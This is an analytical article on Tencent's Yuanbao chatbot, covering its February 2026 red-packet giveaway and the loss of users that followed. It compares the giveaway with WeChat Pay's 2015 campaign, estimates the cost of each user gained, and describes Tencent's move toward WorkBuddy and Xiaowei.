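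The change of course became public on 18 November, when Tencent presented its third-quarter results. President Martin Lau said on the earnings call that "元宝没有我们预期的那样成功" ("Yuanbao has not been as successful as we expected"). ITHome's *腾讯大幅削减元宝投入* (2026) reports that he introduced the remark by saying everyone could see it. He said user numbers were no longer Yuanbao's only goal, and that Tencent had gone back to improving the model's abilities and was making good progress. Tencent had also sharply cut its spending on the app.

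TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026) adds that other businesses could now use Yuanbao's recently launched AI search service. Yuanbao was to serve people looking for information and advice, while WorkBuddy handled office tasks and an assistant called Xiaowei worked inside WeChat. This role was narrower than the one Ma had described to staff in January, when Yuanbao was also meant to bring people together in groups.

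In these reports, Lau did not blame the red packets or give a new user total. Since he had dropped user growth as the main aim, a smaller audience would no longer count as a failure by itself. That makes the new goal convenient for Tencent, but it is also reasonable. Tencent had bought a very large audience in February and most of it had left, so there was little point in buying another before the product improved.

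### Xiaowei

Xiaowei is a personal assistant inside WeChat. It helps with messages and small tools and carries out errands through mini programs, the apps that shops and services run within WeChat. Tencent was still testing it with a limited but growing group of users in November.

Zhang Jun, Tencent's public relations director, announced that Xiaowei already had 30 million daily users, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026). This was the first figure the company had released for it. WeChat had 1.449 billion monthly accounts at the end of September, according to 第一财经's *腾讯微信及WeChat合并月活账户数同比增长2%* (2026), so only about 2% of them used Xiaowei on a given day.

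Xiaowei had nearly as many users in a day as Yuanbao had in a month, so Yuanbao's daily audience must have been considerably smaller than Xiaowei's. In September, about 18% of Qwen's monthly users and about 43% of Doubao's opened the app on a given day. If Yuanbao's share was between those two, as its frequency of use suggests, it had 7 to 16 million daily users. It had about 7 million in January, before the giveaway.

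The comparison favors Xiaowei a little. People have WeChat open all day, so trying the assistant takes no effort, and Tencent did not explain what counts as using it, so the total might include someone who tapped it once by accident. But this ease of access is a real advantage, because Tencent had to persuade people to install Yuanbao and remember to open it, and it doesn't have to do that for Xiaowei.

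Xiaowei also marked a change from January, when Ma defended the decision not to give WeChat a single central AI entrance. An assistant for the whole app is at least close to one, though Tencent tested it gradually, in keeping with Ma's preference for moving step by step. Tencent also expected Xiaowei to cost less per quarter after its full launch than Yuanbao had cost earlier in the year.

### WorkBuddy

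WorkBuddy is an agent for office work and programming. It can open files, analyse data and write reports as well as answer questions. Tencent put more people on it in July, when it moved the QClaw business and part of the QClaw team into WorkBuddy's department. QClaw is Tencent's agent for individuals.

WorkBuddy grew quickly after that. Xsignal counted 11.4 million monthly users in August, 73% more than in July. QuestMobile counted 32.35 million in September, approaching Yuanbao's 37.33 million. Xsignal's and QuestMobile's figures may differ partly because of growth and partly because the firms may count people who use WorkBuddy on computers differently. In November, Tencent reported more than 10 million daily users for WorkBuddy.

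Those users used over 100 trillion tokens a day, more than the users of any other AI product in China, according to TMTPost's summary of the results. With 10 million users, that is about 10 million tokens each, more than anyone reads or writes in a day. An agent uses so many because it works through documents, checks its results and often rereads the same material.

A high token count shows heavy use but also means higher costs, so it matters whether customers pay. 网易 cites business data showing that WorkBuddy's annualized revenue had recently exceeded US$500 million, more than twice that of Tencent Meeting, and that about 60 of China's 100 largest companies were customers. The article presents these figures with some caution. If they are roughly right, they explain much of WorkBuddy's appeal to Tencent, which had just paid to attract tens of millions of chatbot users who brought in little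 money.

However, it was too early to say that WorkBuddy had become a habit. The average user spent only 20 minutes in WorkBuddy in August, according to Xsignal, less than people spent in ByteDance's older office tool, Coze.

In remarks quoted by 凤凰网科技, Zhang listed WorkBuddy, Xiaowei and Tencent's latest model, Hy4, as the quarter's AI successes, but did not include Yuanbao.

### Why people left

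The simplest explanation is that Tencent stopped paying users. This fits February very well, since Yuanbao's daily audience collapsed within days of the last red packet. Tencent had also put a download link for the app in WeChat for a limited time in 2025, and Dolphin Research attributes most of a 1.5-billion-yuan rise in selling expenses in the fourth quarter of that year to recruiting Yuanbao users. If Tencent later cut this promotion too, fewer new people would have replaced those who left.

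This explanation fits the summer decline less well. By June, people who had come only for the packets had had four months to leave, but Yuanbao kept losing users. Lau did not say when Tencent cut its spending. If it was in spring, the cuts may have caused much of the later decline, but if it was in autumn, they were more likely a response to it.

Doubao's experience also counts against promotion as a full explanation. ByteDance's gala campaign ended in February as well, and Doubao kept growing.

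网易 gives more weight to the product. People can keep several assistants on their phones and take each question to whichever answers best, so a red packet may get them to try an app but not to keep using it. QuestMobile's data support this, because Yuanbao users opened the app only about half as often as Doubao users opened theirs. Tencent's decision to return to improving the model suggests its managers saw the same weakness.

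A better model does not guarantee lasting growth, though. In July, after Moonshot released its K3 model, Kimi's monthly users rose 62% to 42 million, by Xsignal's count. They fell almost 18% the next month but were still a third above June's level. DeepSeek's monthly total peaked in April, when it released a preview of its V4 model, and was back to about 160 million by May. Tencent's models also improved during the year, and Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on one agent leaderboard when it came out, but Yuanbao's audience had still shrunk.

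The third explanation is that Yuanbao's purpose inside Tencent was unclear, split between serving the public and serving the cloud business. 网易 adds that the app had shown it could attract users, but not that it could earn money. WorkBuddy brought in corporate customers, so the cloud group had a clear reason to support it.

This explains Tencent's behaviour better than it explains its users'. People who want a recipe don't care which business group runs the assistant they ask. But the confusion may have affected them indirectly, by leaving Yuanbao without any task that it did better than everything else on their phones. Most of its distinctive advantages came from WeChat, which was now building its own assistant.

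The end of the payments therefore best explains the first and steepest part of the fall, and the product's weakness best explains the lack of a recovery afterwards. Conflicts over Yuanbao's role probably mattered most in the autumn, when Tencent had two other assistants that were growing and had to choose which of its assistants deserved more money.

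## Could cash do for a chatbot what it had done for WeChat Pay?

Pony Ma's hope of repeating 2015 depended on red packets working for an AI assistant as they had for WeChat Pay, WeChat's payment service. The earlier packets gave people a reason to set up a wallet they would need again after the holiday. It was much less clear what lasting effect Yuanbao's packets would have.

### How a gift became a wallet

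Suppose that in 2015 a woman received 20 yuan from her nephew in a WeChat red packet. The money went into her WeChat balance, but she had to link a bank card to withdraw it. TechNode reports that WeChat also required a linked card to receive packets above a certain size. Once she linked one, she could also add money, so she might send packets to her sister and two cousins. Each of them would then have a few yuan in WeChat and the same reason to link a card.

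If she did not add a card, the 20 yuan stayed in her wallet, and she could spend it through WeChat. TechNode points out that WeChat Pay gained either way. In an article on Chinese holiday promotions, the venture capital firm a16z calls the packets an opportunity to "unlock payment credentials", meaning the bank details a person must enter before an app can move their money.

Most of the money in WeChat's 2015 red packets came from users. In Tencent's *Q4 FY2014 Earnings Call Transcript* (2015), Martin Lau says that Tencent put in some money, merchants added cash and coupons, and users sent each other far more, in a ratio of very roughly 1 to 10 to 100. If the merchants' share was the 500 million yuan handed out during the gala, Tencent's would have been about 50 million yuan and the users' about 5 billion. In 2026 Tencent supplied the whole billion, and Yuanbao's users had no particular reason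 to add their own money.

### What the packets achieved

Only 4.82 million people took part in WeChat's first campaign on New Year's Eve 2014, and the average packet held 10.7 yuan, according to Xiang's *Approaching 5 Million WeChat Users Participated in the Lucky Money Game* (2014). Xiang writes that a rumour that WeChat Pay had already gained 100 million accounts was probably false, because most people had not yet had time to cash out.

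The numbers grew enormously over the next two years:

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part over the holiday | 8 million | over 150 million | 516 million |
| Packets on New Year's Eve | 16 million | over 1 billion | — |
| Packets over the holiday | 40 million | 3.2 billion | 32.1 billion |

The holiday figures for 2014 come from Lu, the number of people in 2015 from Tencent, and the other holiday figures from the South China Morning Post. The New Year's Eve figures come from *中秋微信红包收发总量达22亿个创新高 超过除夕两倍* (Liu, 2015), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

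The Spring Festival Gala accounts for part of the jump in 2015. The busiest moment came at 10:34 pm, when viewers shook their phones 810 million times in a minute and WeChat sent out 120 million packets, according to *Tech speeds holiday cash gifts*, a China Daily report (Shi, 2015). Shi also writes that people sent 200 times as many packets that night as a year earlier, but by Xinhua's figures it was about 60 times as many. The larger multiple may come from dividing a billion packets by the 4.82 million people who took part in 2014, rather than by the number of packets sent that year.

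The number of people who linked a bank card matters more. According to a16z, the 2015 gala gave Tencent the payment details of more than 200 million users. TechNode called a similar figure a rumour at the time, and a16z's figure is hard to believe because Tencent counted only a little over 150 million participants across the whole promotion. Some people may have linked several cards, but many others must have linked one before the holiday or not at all.

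Tencent itself was more cautious. In its annual results, Tencent (2015) reported that people had linked bank cards to more than 100 million WeChat and QQ accounts, partly because of red packets. Lau told analysts that the number had risen "quite a bit" after the holiday, but didn't say by how much.

Tencent also encouraged repeated use of WeChat Pay by covering bank charges on transfers between people, according to a Barclays report quoted by the South China Morning Post. Barclays said red packets and transfers drove adoption at first, and people later began to pay utility bills and buy things online. By February 2016, WeChat Pay had more than 400 million users.

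The best evidence that people had formed a habit comes from the Mid-Autumn Festival in September 2015, seven months after the gala. Liu reports that people sent each other 2.2 billion packets that day, more than twice as many as on New Year's Eve. One of the most popular amounts was 8.15 yuan, because the festival falls on the fifteenth day of the eighth lunar month. Yuanbao, by contrast, had lost most of its February audience seven months after its own giveaway.

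### What linking a card leaves behind

Linking a bank card takes some effort, but a person only has to do it once, and the wallet is then ready the next time they want to split a restaurant bill. iiMedia Research's *2021年中国春节网络红包专题研究报告* (2021) found that nearly 80% of people who took part in holiday red-packet promotions then linked a card, and that more than half of those had no plans to unlink it. The survey covered several companies' promotions and measured intentions, so it gives only a rough idea of how long cards stayed linked.

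People who tried Yuanbao in February were left with the app and perhaps a few New Year pictures. They may also have learned what an assistant can do, but they could apply that just as well in Doubao. Even the prize money went into their WeChat wallets, so the part of the giveaway most like the 2015 campaign strengthened WeChat Pay again.

A one-time step achieves little by itself, however. The December TMTPost column describes how Chinese banks rewarded customers for opening personal pension accounts after the scheme went nationwide in December 2024. Middlemen began selling new accounts for around 100 yuan each to help branches meet their targets. One bank researcher estimated that only about 22% of people who opened an account paid any money into it.

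WeChat's packets avoided much of this problem because they gave users money in an account and connected them with friends who might send more. An assistant could achieve a similar effect if its first task led naturally to a second. Alibaba tried this with Qwen's vouchers, which introduced people to ordering tea through the app so that they could later order dinner the same way. A New Year picture was less likely to lead to another task because most people need one only once a year.

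### What friends add

A payment service becomes more useful as more people join, which economists call a network effect. If two people in a group of ten have WeChat Pay, only one pair can exchange money. With five users there are 10 pairs, and with all ten there are 45. The last person to join can pay nine others, and each of those nine gains someone they can pay.

In an article on network effects, a16z distinguishes them from viral growth. One person passing a red packet to ten others is viral growth, which can also happen with a joke or a chain letter. The packets' spread became more valuable on WeChat because recipients could then pay each other and, later, shops.

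People also felt some obligation to send money back, so one gift could lead to another without Tencent paying for either. *Online Red Packets* found that users sent some packets in return for ones they had received, and that packets increased participation in a group and strengthened its members' ties.

A chatbot works almost as well for someone whose friends don't use it. If nine relatives install Yuanbao, the tenth gets the same answer about how long to steam a fish. Yuanbao's share links spread much as WeChat's packets had, but after that, neither the sender nor the recipient needed the other to have the app.

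This made Yuanbao easier to join than a payment network, because nobody had to persuade their family first, but also easier to leave. Ma Jinnan makes a similar distinction between services people can switch to alone, such as food delivery, and social networks, where they have to bring their friends. Subsidies often work for the first kind, at least while they last.

### More than one app on a phone

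People move easily between the assistants on their phones. 网易 argues that they rarely change an established payment habit, but they can keep several payment apps too. In early 2016, WeChat Pay and Alipay each had about 400 million users by outside estimates, while an official count found 358 million people in China paying by phone. Some accounts must have been idle, but many people probably had both apps.

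Having both wallets mattered less than having two assistants, because the wallets did nearly the same job. If a shop accepts either, a customer can keep using the familiar one and lose little. Assistants differ more, and anyone can compare them by asking two the same question. Someone who gets a better answer from another app has a reason to open that app first, even if they keep both.

### The university fees

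WeChat Pay's hold on users looks less secure given what happened with universities. It had charged them no fees on non-profit campus payments since 2015. In June 2023, several universities announced that they would stop accepting it because it planned to start charging.

The TMTPost column presents this as a warning about subsidies. According to the column, WeChat spent over a billion yuan and won more than 90% of payments at some universities, but several switched away on the day it planned to introduce a 0.2% fee. News reports from the time support the main point but don't confirm the spending or the market share, and the dispute was more complicated than the column suggests.

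Nanjing University of Science and Technology acted first, on 26 June, citing a 0.2% fee, according to Sixth Tone's *WeChat Pay Service Fee Triggers Backlash and University Bans*. Other universities expected a higher fee. Northwest University announced that it would suspend WeChat Pay from 30 June because a 0.6% fee would begin the next day, Marketing-Interactive's *WeChat Pay apologises for charging higher fees on higher education payments* reports. More than ten universities in four provinces joined in. Alipay charged them nothing for the same transactions.

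WeChat Pay apologised on 29 June. It denied planning a 0.6% fee and said it had meant to charge 0.2% on profit-making business, with half the fee going to the partners that supplied the payment technology. Global Times' *WeChat apologizes, commits to zero fees for non-profit campus payments* (2023) gives online shopping and hotels as examples of such business. Tuition and everyday campus payments would stay free. WeChat had therefore narrowed or clarified its plan but kept some fees. Northwest University and others then lifted their bans.

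On a 15-yuan lunch, a 0.2% fee is only 0.03 yuan and a 0.6% fee is 0.09 yuan. But these fees add up over the thousands of lunches a university serves each day, and Dao Insights' *WeChat Pay in hot water over campus payment confusion* notes that they fell on campus merchants, not students. Students already had Alipay, so a university could drop WeChat Pay at the canteen without making them learn a new app.

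Eight years without fees had made WeChat Pay a convenient default for universities, but it had a stronger hold on groups of friends. A student could pay for lunch with Alipay and still send red packets on WeChat. Ordinary users had also put up with fees before. Sixth Tone reports that WeChat Pay began charging them 0.1% to move money to their banks in 2016 and to pay off credit cards in 2018. Tencent and Alibaba together still held 90% of the mobile payment market in 2023.

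Payment apps without such a social network seem to lose users much more easily. The TMTPost column cites McKinsey analysts who found that people in Southeast Asia chose digital wallets for their points and cashback, and switched when the rewards stopped. Yuanbao was more like those wallets than like WeChat Pay.

### The forecasts of early February

In the first days of the giveaway, critics already expected Yuanbao's new users to leave. On 2 February, Ma Jinnan warned that the giveaway might attract only "passerby users" who would take the money and go. In this view, WeChat's packets had succeeded because recipients could then use the same wallet for transfers, tips and shopping. Yuanbao had no everyday use that followed from receiving a packet.

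*Even a 1 Billion Yuan in Red-packet Giveaway Can't Buy an AI* (Sun, 2026), a TMTPost commentary published the next day, was harsher. Sun argued that linking their bank cards had locked people into WeChat Pay, but that a red packet could not correct a chatbot's mistakes. If Yuanbao's answers were worse than its rivals', Sun wrote, "the day the red envelopes run out is the day users leave". Tencent would then have paid to teach people habits they would take to a competitor.

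Sun compares Yuanbao with Internet Explorer, which came with every Windows computer but still lost to Google's faster Chrome. Sun argues that promotion can decide a contest between similar services, such as two food-delivery apps, but that AI models were improving so quickly that a company should put its money into the model instead.

Both critics were right about the departures, which began within days of the last packet. But Sun's explanation goes too far. It leaves almost no room for any assistant but the most intelligent, yet Doubao became the market leader partly through traffic from ByteDance's other apps. DeepSeek, which Sun praises for winning users through ability alone, lost 15% of its monthly users in the year to September 2026. Sun's examples of demanding work, such as programming and analysing a 500-page business plan, also have little to do with what most people asked of Yuanbao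 over the holiday. Many of them may have left because they had nothing more to ask, without comparing its answers with another assistant's.

### The case for trying anyway

Yuanbao Pai was Tencent's best answer to the objection that people can use a chatbot alone. If relatives had used the AI together in a group, each would have lost something by leaving, as they would with WeChat Pay. Ma Jinnan recognises this aim but doubts that groups of friends wanted an AI member. It might interrupt an enjoyable conversation, or offer the best answer when they only wanted to chat. In work groups it could take minutes and send reminders, but it could also add to the messages members already had to read.

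Yuanbao kept shrinking through the summer, which weakens the argument that a single holiday was too short a test. WeChat's first campaign disappointed some people in 2014, but WeChat Pay then grew between the holidays as people linked cards and found new uses for them. A better model could still bring people back to Yuanbao, but that would be weak evidence that the red packets had a delayed effect.

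The economist Pan Helin, whom the TMTPost column cites, offers a more limited defence of red packets, arguing that they help most with people who have never used AI and much less with those who already use it. A few yuan can be reason enough for a grandmother who has never spoken to an assistant to try one, but someone who asks Doubao questions every day will probably take the money and go back to Doubao.

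Tencent reached many people in smaller cities, but it does not appear to have said how many participants were new to AI. It offered the packets to everyone, so it paid experienced users on the same terms as the beginners the money was most likely to help. A beginner who came to like AI through Yuanbao could still switch to another assistant.

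## What did the giveaway cost for each user gained?

If Tencent paid out the whole 1 billion yuan, it spent about 9 yuan (US$1.20) on each of the 114 million people who used Yuanbao that month. The same sum divided by the app's growth in users over a full year is about 230 yuan (US$32) per additional user. The cost of each user Tencent gained because of the giveaway could be quite different from both figures.

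### From 9 yuan to 230

Dividing by 114 million gives the most flattering answer, because it treats everyone who opened the app as a gain. About 33 million people had used Yuanbao in a month the previous autumn. Without them, there were roughly 81 million newcomers, at 12 yuan each. The price rises further with each stricter idea of what Tencent was buying:

| Who counts as a user gained | Number | Cost each |
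|---|---|---|
| Everyone who used Yuanbao in the month | 114 million | 9 yuan |
| Monthly users above the earlier 33 million | 81 million | 12 yuan |
| Extra daily users at the peak, by QuestMobile's estimate | 33.5 million | 30 yuan |
| Newcomers still there in September, if half the earlier users had left | 21 million | 48 yuan |
| Net gain in monthly users, September 2025 to September 2026 | 4.3 million | 231 yuan |

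The lower prices are fairly ordinary for China. The December TMTPost column, whose pseudonymous writer works on attracting users, describes promoters who handed out cups and tissues outside offices and universities around 2022 and earned 10 to 20 yuan for each person they got to download an app. When some platforms began paying only for recruits who came back the next day or logged in seven days in a row, the promoters refused the work, evidently because they expected few recruits to return.

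Many of Yuanbao's new users might have passed that seven-day test, but Tencent was paying them to log in each day. A comparable test for them would have needed to start on 18 February, after the last daily packet.

Even a cost of 230 yuan per user has precedent. In December 2020, Google Pay offered US$21 to anyone who invited a friend and another US$21 to the friend, so each new user could cost about 300 yuan. Chinese speakers in the United States began trading invitations in WeChat groups. Google responded by cutting the limit from ten friends to three and paying only after the friend had made a payment of at least US$10.

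How much a company can afford to spend to gain a user depends on how much that user eventually earns it. If a Yuanbao user brought in 1 yuan of profit a month, Tencent would recover 12 yuan in a year, but 230 yuan in about 19 years. Yuanbao was not yet making much money from its users, so even at 12 yuan each, Tencent was relying on future profits.

### Why the 230 yuan is so uncertain

The net gain of 4.3 million is the difference between two much larger estimates, so a small error in either changes the cost per user a lot. If Yuanbao had 32 million monthly users in September 2025 instead of 33 million, the gain was 5.3 million and each new user cost about 190 yuan, while if it had 34 million, each cost about 300 yuan. The two estimates may also come from different firms, so some of the apparent growth could be due to different counting methods.

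The billion was also only part of what Tencent spent promoting Yuanbao that year. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Tencent spent 13.0 billion yuan on selling and marketing across the company, 26% more than a year earlier, mainly because it promoted AI apps and games more heavily. If about a billion of that went on recruiting Yuanbao users, in line with Dolphin Research's estimate, adding it to the giveaway doubles the cost of each additional user to about 460 yuan. That figure still excludes advertising in the other three quarters.

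A harder problem is that Yuanbao's user numbers would have changed even without the giveaway. If they would have fallen to 25 million by September as people moved to Doubao, the giveaway accounted for 12 million users, at about 80 yuan each. But if they would have grown as fast as the market for AI apps, Yuanbao would have reached 60 million users, far more than it actually had. In that case the giveaway gained no users, so there is no cost per user to calculate.

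The second case is less likely, since Yuanbao had no obvious reason to keep pace with the market.

The 230 yuan figure is also based on a September total, so it leaves out someone who used Yuanbao every day from February to August and then stopped. Tencent still had six months to learn from that person's questions or offer them something else.

### People who would have come anyway

An incremental user is someone who would not have come without the reward. According to the TMTPost column, most public accounts of Chinese subsidy campaigns leave out incremental users and measure success by daily users, chart positions and how many people stay once the money stops.

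In the column's example, a promotion brings in 10 million new users, but 6 million of them would have come within three months anyway. The promotion therefore gained the company only 4 million users, and each cost 2.5 times as much as if all 10 million were counted. At that rate, Yuanbao's 12 yuan per newcomer would become about 31 yuan.

For Yuanbao in February, 60% is probably too high. It would mean that 49 million people were about to start using an app that had taken well over a year to reach 33 million. Most of the holiday users very likely came because of the money or the publicity around it.

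Someone who was already curious about Yuanbao is more likely to keep using it than someone who wanted a few yuan. Suppose that, out of 100 newcomers, 80 came for the money and 20 would have come anyway. Six months later, 4 of the 80 and 10 of the 20 still use the app. At 12 yuan per newcomer, Tencent has spent 1,200 yuan, or about 86 yuan for each of the 14 remaining users. But it would have had 10 of them without the giveaway, so the 4 it gained cost 300 yuan each.

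Counting only the people who stay can still credit the reward with users who would have joined without it.

Some companies try to predict who will respond to a reward and pay only those people, a method called uplift modelling. Money is wasted on people who would come anyway and on people who would not come for any amount. An offer can also drive customers away. In the column's example, a contented customer is annoyed by a message offering 20 yuan to come back and starts looking at competitors. Tencent did not limit Yuanbao's giveaway to people it predicted would respond.

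### Leaving some people out

The most reliable way to count the users a giveaway added is to withhold the offer from a random group of eligible people and later compare them with those who received it. According to the TMTPost column, companies commonly leave out about 5% of people and compare the groups a month or two after the rewards end.

Here is how the sum might look for a promotion aimed at 1 million people, costing 9.5 million yuan:

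| | Offered the reward | Offered nothing |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Still using the app two months later | 76,000 | 3,000 |
| Share | 8% | 6% |

The 9.5 million yuan in rewards brought in about 19,000 additional users, at about 500 yuan each. Of the people offered the reward, 76,000 use the app, but about 57,000 of them would presumably have used it anyway, since 6% of the people who were offered nothing also use it. Dividing the money by all 76,000 users gives a lower figure, 125 yuan each, because it counts those 57,000 as gained.

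Users have to be assigned at random, because people who choose for themselves usually differ in other ways. The column describes a product in Southeast Asia that let users pick between two rewards for inviting friends. Those who took a fixed sum per friend brought in 1.2 people on average, while those who chose a larger prize, which they got only if they reached a target in time, brought in 1.8. The second scheme may have worked better, or it may simply have appealed to people with more friends.

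The best-known published test of this kind comes from the shopping site eBay. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) studied the advertisements eBay bought on search engines. When eBay stopped paying for ads shown to people who searched for it by name, almost all of those people reached the site through the free search result instead.

The researchers then switched off eBay's other search advertisements in randomly chosen parts of the United States and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. The advertisements influenced new and occasional customers, but eBay spent most of the money reaching regular customers, who bought just as much without them. The average return was negative. Ordinary calculations had made the advertising look very profitable because they credited it with purchases by people who had clicked on the advertisements.

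eBay's results show that a company can badly misjudge what its spending achieved, even with excellent records of who clicked and who bought. They can't be used to estimate Yuanbao's results, because they concern search advertisements rather than red packets. The pattern among eBay's customers does, however, resemble Pan Helin's argument that red packets have the most effect on people who have never used AI.

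### Why this is hard at Spring Festival

Tencent could not easily have hidden the giveaway from 5% of the country, because Yuanbao's red packets were in the news and in family chats for over two weeks. The TMTPost column makes the same point about red packets during the televised gala, which the whole country can see on the same evening.

Even a randomized experiment might have misjudged the giveaway's effect, because users sent each other share links. Suppose Tencent had picked a control group of WeChat accounts at random, shown them no advertisements for Yuanbao and made them ineligible for prizes. Some of them would soon have received share links from relatives. If Tencent let them claim the packets, they would no longer belong in the control group. If it refused, some might delete the app in annoyance, leaving the group using Yuanbao less than it would have without a giveaway and making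 the red packets look more effective than they were. Others might install Yuanbao out of curiosity, which would make the red packets look less effective.

Choosing whole regions, as eBay did, would have helped only a little, because family group chats cross provincial borders and many people travel home for the holiday.

The alternative is to estimate from past data how many people would have come without a reward. This works reasonably well in a quiet month. But in February 2026, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were also running promotions, the market was growing quickly, and new AI models were coming out within days of each other, so January's figures were a poor guide to how many users Yuanbao would have gained without the giveaway.

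Tencent could still have used the lottery to test whether larger prizes made users more likely to stay. Chance decided who won 5 yuan and who won 0.1 yuan, so Tencent could have taken people who had made the same number of draws and compared how many in each group were still using Yuanbao in April. This would not show the effect of the giveaway as a whole, because everyone in the comparison had taken part. To compare users who received an offer with users who didn't, Tencent could have left some people out of a less publicized one, such as the extra packets it planned for Yuanbao Pai on 21 February.

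Company politics can also get in the way. A team judged by its number of new users makes its results look worse if it leaves people out. Managers in a race for market share may fear losing the unpaid 5% to competitors. They also tend to review a campaign within about a week of its end, far too early to tell who will stay. The column's writer says that growth teams nevertheless use such groups routinely, but that most of their experiments run for little more than two months and so can't show whether a habit lasts a year.

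Tencent does not appear to have published a comparison of this kind for Yuanbao.

### Advertising and computing

Besides the prizes, Tencent had to pay to advertise the giveaway and to run the AI that people used to earn their draws. It does not seem to have disclosed what it spent on either.

Tencent's accounts allow a rough estimate of the advertising cost. Its *Announcement of the Results for the Three Months Ended 31 March 2026* (2026) lists 11.3 billion yuan of selling and marketing expenses, 3.5 billion more than a year earlier, an increase Tencent attributes mainly to promoting its AI apps and games. If the entire increase had gone to Yuanbao, prizes included, each of the 81 million newcomers would have cost 43 yuan, and each user in the net gain about 800. Both figures are high-end estimates, since some of the money must have gone to new games.

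Tencent's marketing expenses fell 13% from the previous quarter because it promoted games and esports less at that time of year, but its spending on promoting AI apps rose. The giveaway therefore added to an already expensive campaign, or at least did not replace much of it.

Advertising inside WeChat is harder to price. Tencent owns the space, so promoting Yuanbao there might cost little in cash. But Tencent could have sold the same space to another company, and the lost income is a cost even if it never appears in the accounts.

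Users made about a billion pictures and other creations, which allows a rough estimate of Tencent's computing costs. At an illustrative 0.1 yuan each, they would have cost 100 million yuan, a tenth of the prize money. Conversations with the assistant would add to that. Computing would probably have cost about as much as the prizes only if each creation cost close to 1 yuan.

### The billion beside Tencent's other AI spending

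Tencent spent 18 billion yuan (US$2.6 billion) on its new AI products in 2025, including more than 7 billion in the fourth quarter, according to *Tencent to Double AI Spending, President Says* (Zheng, 2026). Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said these sums covered only Hunyuan and Yuanbao, not AI in Tencent's existing products or the cost of supplying processors to cloud customers. He expected to more than double the investment in 2026, which would take it above 36 billion yuan.

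The giveaway was small compared with Tencent's spending on Hunyuan and Yuanbao, which was about a billion yuan every thirteen days in late 2025.

Lau described the new spending as "upfront investments" rather than ongoing operating expenses. Lin (2026), in *Tencent beats Q4 expectations, but rising AI costs weigh on outlook*, sees this as the central debate about the company's results, because the costs would reduce profits well before it was clear that the products could make money. Lau's description fits a language model better than a red packet. Tencent can use a model in several products for some time, but a red packet has lasting value only if the recipient stays, or at least learns something that brings them back.

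For 2026, Tencent reports its operating profit with and without the new AI products. The difference shows how much those products reduced profit in each quarter:

| Quarter of 2026 | Profit without new AI products | Profit with them | Difference | Selling and marketing expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84.4 | 75.6 | 8.8 | 11.3 |
| Second | 86.1 | 75.6 | 10.5 | 11.9 |
| Third | 83.3 | 68.1 | 15.2 | 12.1 |

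All amounts are in billions of yuan. The second-quarter profits come from Tencent's results slides (2026), and the second-quarter marketing expenses come from its filing for that quarter. The third-quarter figures come from the filing of 18 November. Tencent uses an adjusted measure of profit that excludes, among other things, the cost of paying staff in shares.

The differences add up to 34.5 billion yuan in nine months, nearly twice the spending for all of 2025. The two totals are not quite comparable, because the 2026 figures cover more products, including WorkBuddy and later Xiaowei. They are also losses, after subtracting whatever the products earned, so Tencent must have spent more than 34.5 billion. Even so, Tencent was spending on the scale Lau had announced in March.

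If the prizes from the seventeen-day promotion count as a first-quarter expense, they made up about 11% of that quarter's loss of 8.8 billion yuan.

Tencent spent even more on equipment. 郑 (2026) reports in *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* that its capital spending reached 166 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. This spending should not be added to the losses in the table, because Tencent deducts equipment costs from profit gradually over later years, and some of the equipment serves cloud customers or older products.

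The makeup of the losses changed during the year. Marketing expenses rose 44% year on year in the first quarter, 26% in the second and only 6% in the third, while the loss on new AI products kept growing. 卫夕指北 (2026) calculates in *小微日活3000万* that these products lost only about 2 billion yuan in the third quarter before research, marketing and administration. Most of that quarter's 15.2 billion yuan loss therefore came from those other costs, chiefly research. Tencent's company-wide research spending rose 42% to 32.4 billion yuan.

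Tencent was already moving some of the money to other products before Lau spoke publicly in November about the cuts to Yuanbao. AlphaSense's *Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings* (2026), a summary of the August results call, describes management shifting spending within its AI budget once it saw WorkBuddy taking off. By the third quarter, Tencent was citing WorkBuddy as the example when explaining why it was still spending more to promote its AI apps.
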